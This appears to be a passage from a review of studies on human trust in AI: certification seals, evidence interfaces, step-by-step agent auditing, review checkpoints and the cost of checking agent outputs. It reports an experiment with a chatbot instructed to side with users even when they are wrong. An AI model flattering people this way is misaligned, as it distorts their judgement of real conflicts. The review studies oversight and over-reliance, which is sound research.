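| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Mean sum invested | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median sum invested | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

The type of assurance explained only 0.3% of the variation in trust among the three AI groups, which could easily be due to chance. The differences in the sums invested could also be due to chance (p = 0.54). A few different choices could move the verified AI's high median investment a long way, because people favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000.

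Assurance did make people feel they understood the adviser better, and this explained about 4% of the variation. Tausch and colleagues welcome the result but did not test whether people's understanding was correct. A user who wrongly feels better informed could become less careful.

The researchers then told half of the participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Average trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after the gain (Cohen's d = 1.25). Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. People reacted this strongly even though the researchers had named market conditions as one cause of the result.

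One investment result is weak evidence of an adviser's quality because a good adviser can lose money in a bad market. The participants still gave it much more weight than the formal proof, perhaps because they could understand a profit immediately and had read only a brief description of formal verification.

Tausch and colleagues found no clear sign that a loss damaged trust more when the AI was certified or verified. They had also expected this effect, because people would feel let down.

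The money was imaginary, so participants had little reason to study the evidence. The attention check covered only who had managed the portfolio, so it doesn't show whether people overlooked the certificate, misunderstood it or didn't believe it. The study is good evidence that a short description of a certificate or proof has little effect on laypeople's stated trust, but weaker evidence about people investing their own savings.

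### Why studies of labels disagree

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) also found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal, whose trust rose. Participants understood verification seals the least but wanted them the most, so people's stated preferences are a poor guide to which evidence they can use.

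Scharowski et al. (2023) report more favourable results in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and found that labels increased trust and willingness to use AI. Labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more than about performance, which seems reasonable if the label concerns data handling.

The studies may disagree because of a tipping point. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) discusses the theory that labels make the most difference for moderately trustworthy systems and less for those at either extreme. But the studies also used different labels and questions, and nobody has isolated the cause. To learn whether labels help people choose well, researchers would have to give participants good and bad systems, with labels of varying accuracy, and see which systems they chose.

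### When trust falls and behaviour doesn't

A lawyer who checks a brief's citations still can't see which cases it omitted. PaperTrail, an interface for questions about research papers, tries to show such omissions by listing relevant claims that an AI's answer left out. It also splits the answer into separate claims, links each one to evidence in the papers and marks unsupported claims.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested it on 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary links to source passages:

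| Measure | Ordinary links | PaperTrail | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Significant (d = 0.44) |
| Reliance (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 | Not significant |
| Confidence in their own work (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | Not significant |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Significant |

PaperTrail made people more sceptical, but they kept as much of the AI's text as before. Lack of time is a plausible reason. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per draft, the system was slow, and the material came from four technical papers of at least 11 pages each. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure, and one said it made them rely on the AI more and check less.

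The result doesn't show that participants relied on the AI too much. The reliance score measures how many words they changed, so someone who checked every claim and found no errors would get the same score as someone who never read the draft. The study also can't show whether the lower trust was more accurate, because it did not compare people's trust with the quality of the answers. With 26 participants, it could easily have missed a modest change in editing.

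A much larger experiment found a similar pattern with warnings. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no label. Others saw a label stating that the chatbot was an AI, a label warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with an added sentence about the harm this can do.

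The simple AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by d = 0.11 and trust in its moral qualities by d = 0.16 to 0.18. The warnings did not significantly change how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI but not how much it influences them. Their data support the claim about influence better for people's willingness to repair the conflict, which hardly changed, than for their belief that they were right. The warnings reduced that belief by an estimated 0.08 to 0.09, nearly as much as they reduced trust in performance. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.2, so the warnings may have had a small effect on that belief that even this experiment could not confirm.

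Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from an AI. Sources that people could check reduced their reliance on wrong answers. Explanations may therefore persuade people without helping them spot errors. People can use sources to find errors if they have time to check them.

### Checking an agent while it works

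An agent can make a dozen decisions before anyone sees the result. PISTA, an experimental agent for Excel, pauses whenever it changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps. It then shows the formula it used, the cells it changed and its reasons, and the user can correct that step before the agent continues.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 16 people completed one task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Participants gave fuller accounts of what PISTA had done, averaging 4.38 relevant points compared with 2.94 for the other version. They also found slightly more problems per session with PISTA (2.12 compared with 1.75), but the study reports no significant difference, and the count includes problems that the tool itself flagged.

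Their finished work was hardly better with PISTA, meeting 53% of the requirements compared with 50% without it. Yet in interviews participants said they trusted PISTA more because they could inspect each step, and one felt less need to check thoroughly. Sabouri and colleagues see this as trust earned through participation. But watching the agent work may instead have reassured people about results that still met only about half the requirements. The study is too small to decide between these interpretations, and it did not test whether people's trust matched the quality of each result.

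Requiring people to approve an agent's work doesn't guarantee that they check it. CoSLR, a system for writing literature reviews, has three checkpoints where the researcher must approve the search strategy, choose the papers and validate the final report. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 of them chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and interprets those ratings as willingness to accept the output unchecked. Another 22 were neutral, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

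This is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how people behave at checkpoints. Someone may say she trusts a summary and still read the papers before publishing under her own name. Islam and colleagues had no comparison group without checkpoints, so they can't say whether the checkpoints made people more careful, less careful or neither.

### Letting someone else check

Most people will never inspect an audit trail or a proof, and they shouldn't have to. In Schlicker and colleagues' model, one person's assessment can instead become a cue for the next person. For example, an assessor examines a hospital's scan-reading software and issues a certificate, the hospital buys the software partly because of the certificate, and a patient trusts it because the hospital uses it.

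Delegation lets the patient benefit from expertise and access she lacks, but information can get lost at each step. Suppose the software has a serious fault. If the assessor has a 90% chance of finding it, the certification body a 90% chance of refusing certification in response, and the hospital a 90% chance of heeding the refusal, the patient is protected only 73% of the time (0.9³). She may also count the certificate, the hospital's purchase and her doctor's recommendation as three separate checks, even though the hospital and the doctor both relied on the assessor.

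The people in this chain need different evidence. A regulator needs the original records and the power to demand more. A professional buyer can use a test report or the exact property that a proof covers, and can ask the supplier about gaps. Tausch and colleagues suggest that formal verification may influence such buyers more than it influenced their participants, but they have not tested this. Expertise alone may not be enough to make people act on better evidence. Of PaperTrail's 26 participants, 24 had a master's degree or a doctorate, yet they did not edit more when they had better evidence. A hospital that wants its experts to check a supplier's claims has to give them time.

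A patient mainly needs to know what the assessor checked, what they left out, who paid for the work and where to complain, all of which can fit on a label.

### The case for seals and summaries

A good label saves time and makes products easy to compare. Fischer and colleagues showed 16 practitioners AI labels modelled on the EU's energy labels, which summarise a model's performance and its use of resources. The practitioners liked the labels' simplicity compared with research papers, model cards and other formats, and thought they would help decision-makers who are not AI experts. One called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". These responses are evidence that the labels appeal to practitioners, but not that they improve decisions. The sample was also small and included few novices, and five of the participants had worked with at least one of the researchers.

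Labels can also protect people who pay no attention to them. Few airline passengers have heard of DO-178B, but they benefit if an aviation authority uses DO-178B evidence to keep bad software out of aircraft. Certifying robo-advisers could likewise be worthwhile, even though it had no effect on investors' trust, if bad advisers failed certification and banks refused to use them.

People may read too much into seals. Tausch and colleagues describe earlier research on WebTrust, a seal that covered an online shop's security and business practices. Shoppers who saw it expected better products, even though nobody had checked the products. A dishonest company can exploit this by displaying a genuine seal for one quality when customers care about another. A seal that is easy to get may also attract the worst companies, as the TRUSTe study found.

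*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) accepts evidence from outside a model's development, such as a certificate, if it supports a conclusion about whether the model is trustworthy. A seal is more likely to meet this standard if assessors withdraw it when a product gets worse. The seal could name the property checked, the product version and the date, and link to the assessor's report, which would keep most of the benefit of simplicity.

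### Time and timing

Checking has to be worth the time it takes. Suppose the online shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds and gets 20 wrong. At three minutes each, checking them all takes a person 50 hours. At €20 an hour, this costs €1,000, or €50 for each error caught, even if the reviewer catches all 20. If the average wrong refund costs the shop less than €50, checking every refund loses money.

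Now suppose the shop's records show that 15 of the 20 errors are in 100 proposals of certain kinds. Checking those proposals takes five hours and costs under €7 per error caught. The shop would still pay the other five wrong refunds, so it should also check a random sample of the remaining proposals in case the pattern of errors changes.

Reviewers also weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, though less explicitly. Sabouri and colleagues cite Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to verify, but that people tend to accept the AI's answer when checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. They also cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who reduced over-reliance by making people think before accepting AI advice. However, people preferred the less demanding designs, with which they performed worse.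 A company that chooses its review screen by user satisfaction may therefore choose one with which reviewers perform worse.

The amount of detail also matters. Eight people who tried an early version of PISTA found very small steps disruptive and very large ones hard to verify. If one formula changes 500 cells, showing the formula and the cells it uses is more helpful than highlighting all 500. Similarly, the shop's reviewer should see the customer's photograph, the amount and the relevant policy section beside the "approve" button, rather than a complete run log.

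Presenting evidence at the moment of decision lets the reviewer act before the money is transferred. There is little direct evidence on which interventions work best at that moment. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates whether a user trusts it too much and then intervenes. Corrections narrowed the gap between trust and estimated trustworthiness in all six cases of over-trust where they occurred. But six cases are very few, and because the estimate of trustworthiness depended on an observer's judgements, the gap could have narrowed without the user's trust falling.

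The shop can run a more useful test on its own approval screen. It can plant refunds it knows are wrong among the real ones, randomly assign reviewers to the old or new screen, and measure how many errors they catch, how many good refunds they refuse and how long they take. The test should last weeks, because reviewers who check carefully at first may approve almost everything after a month.
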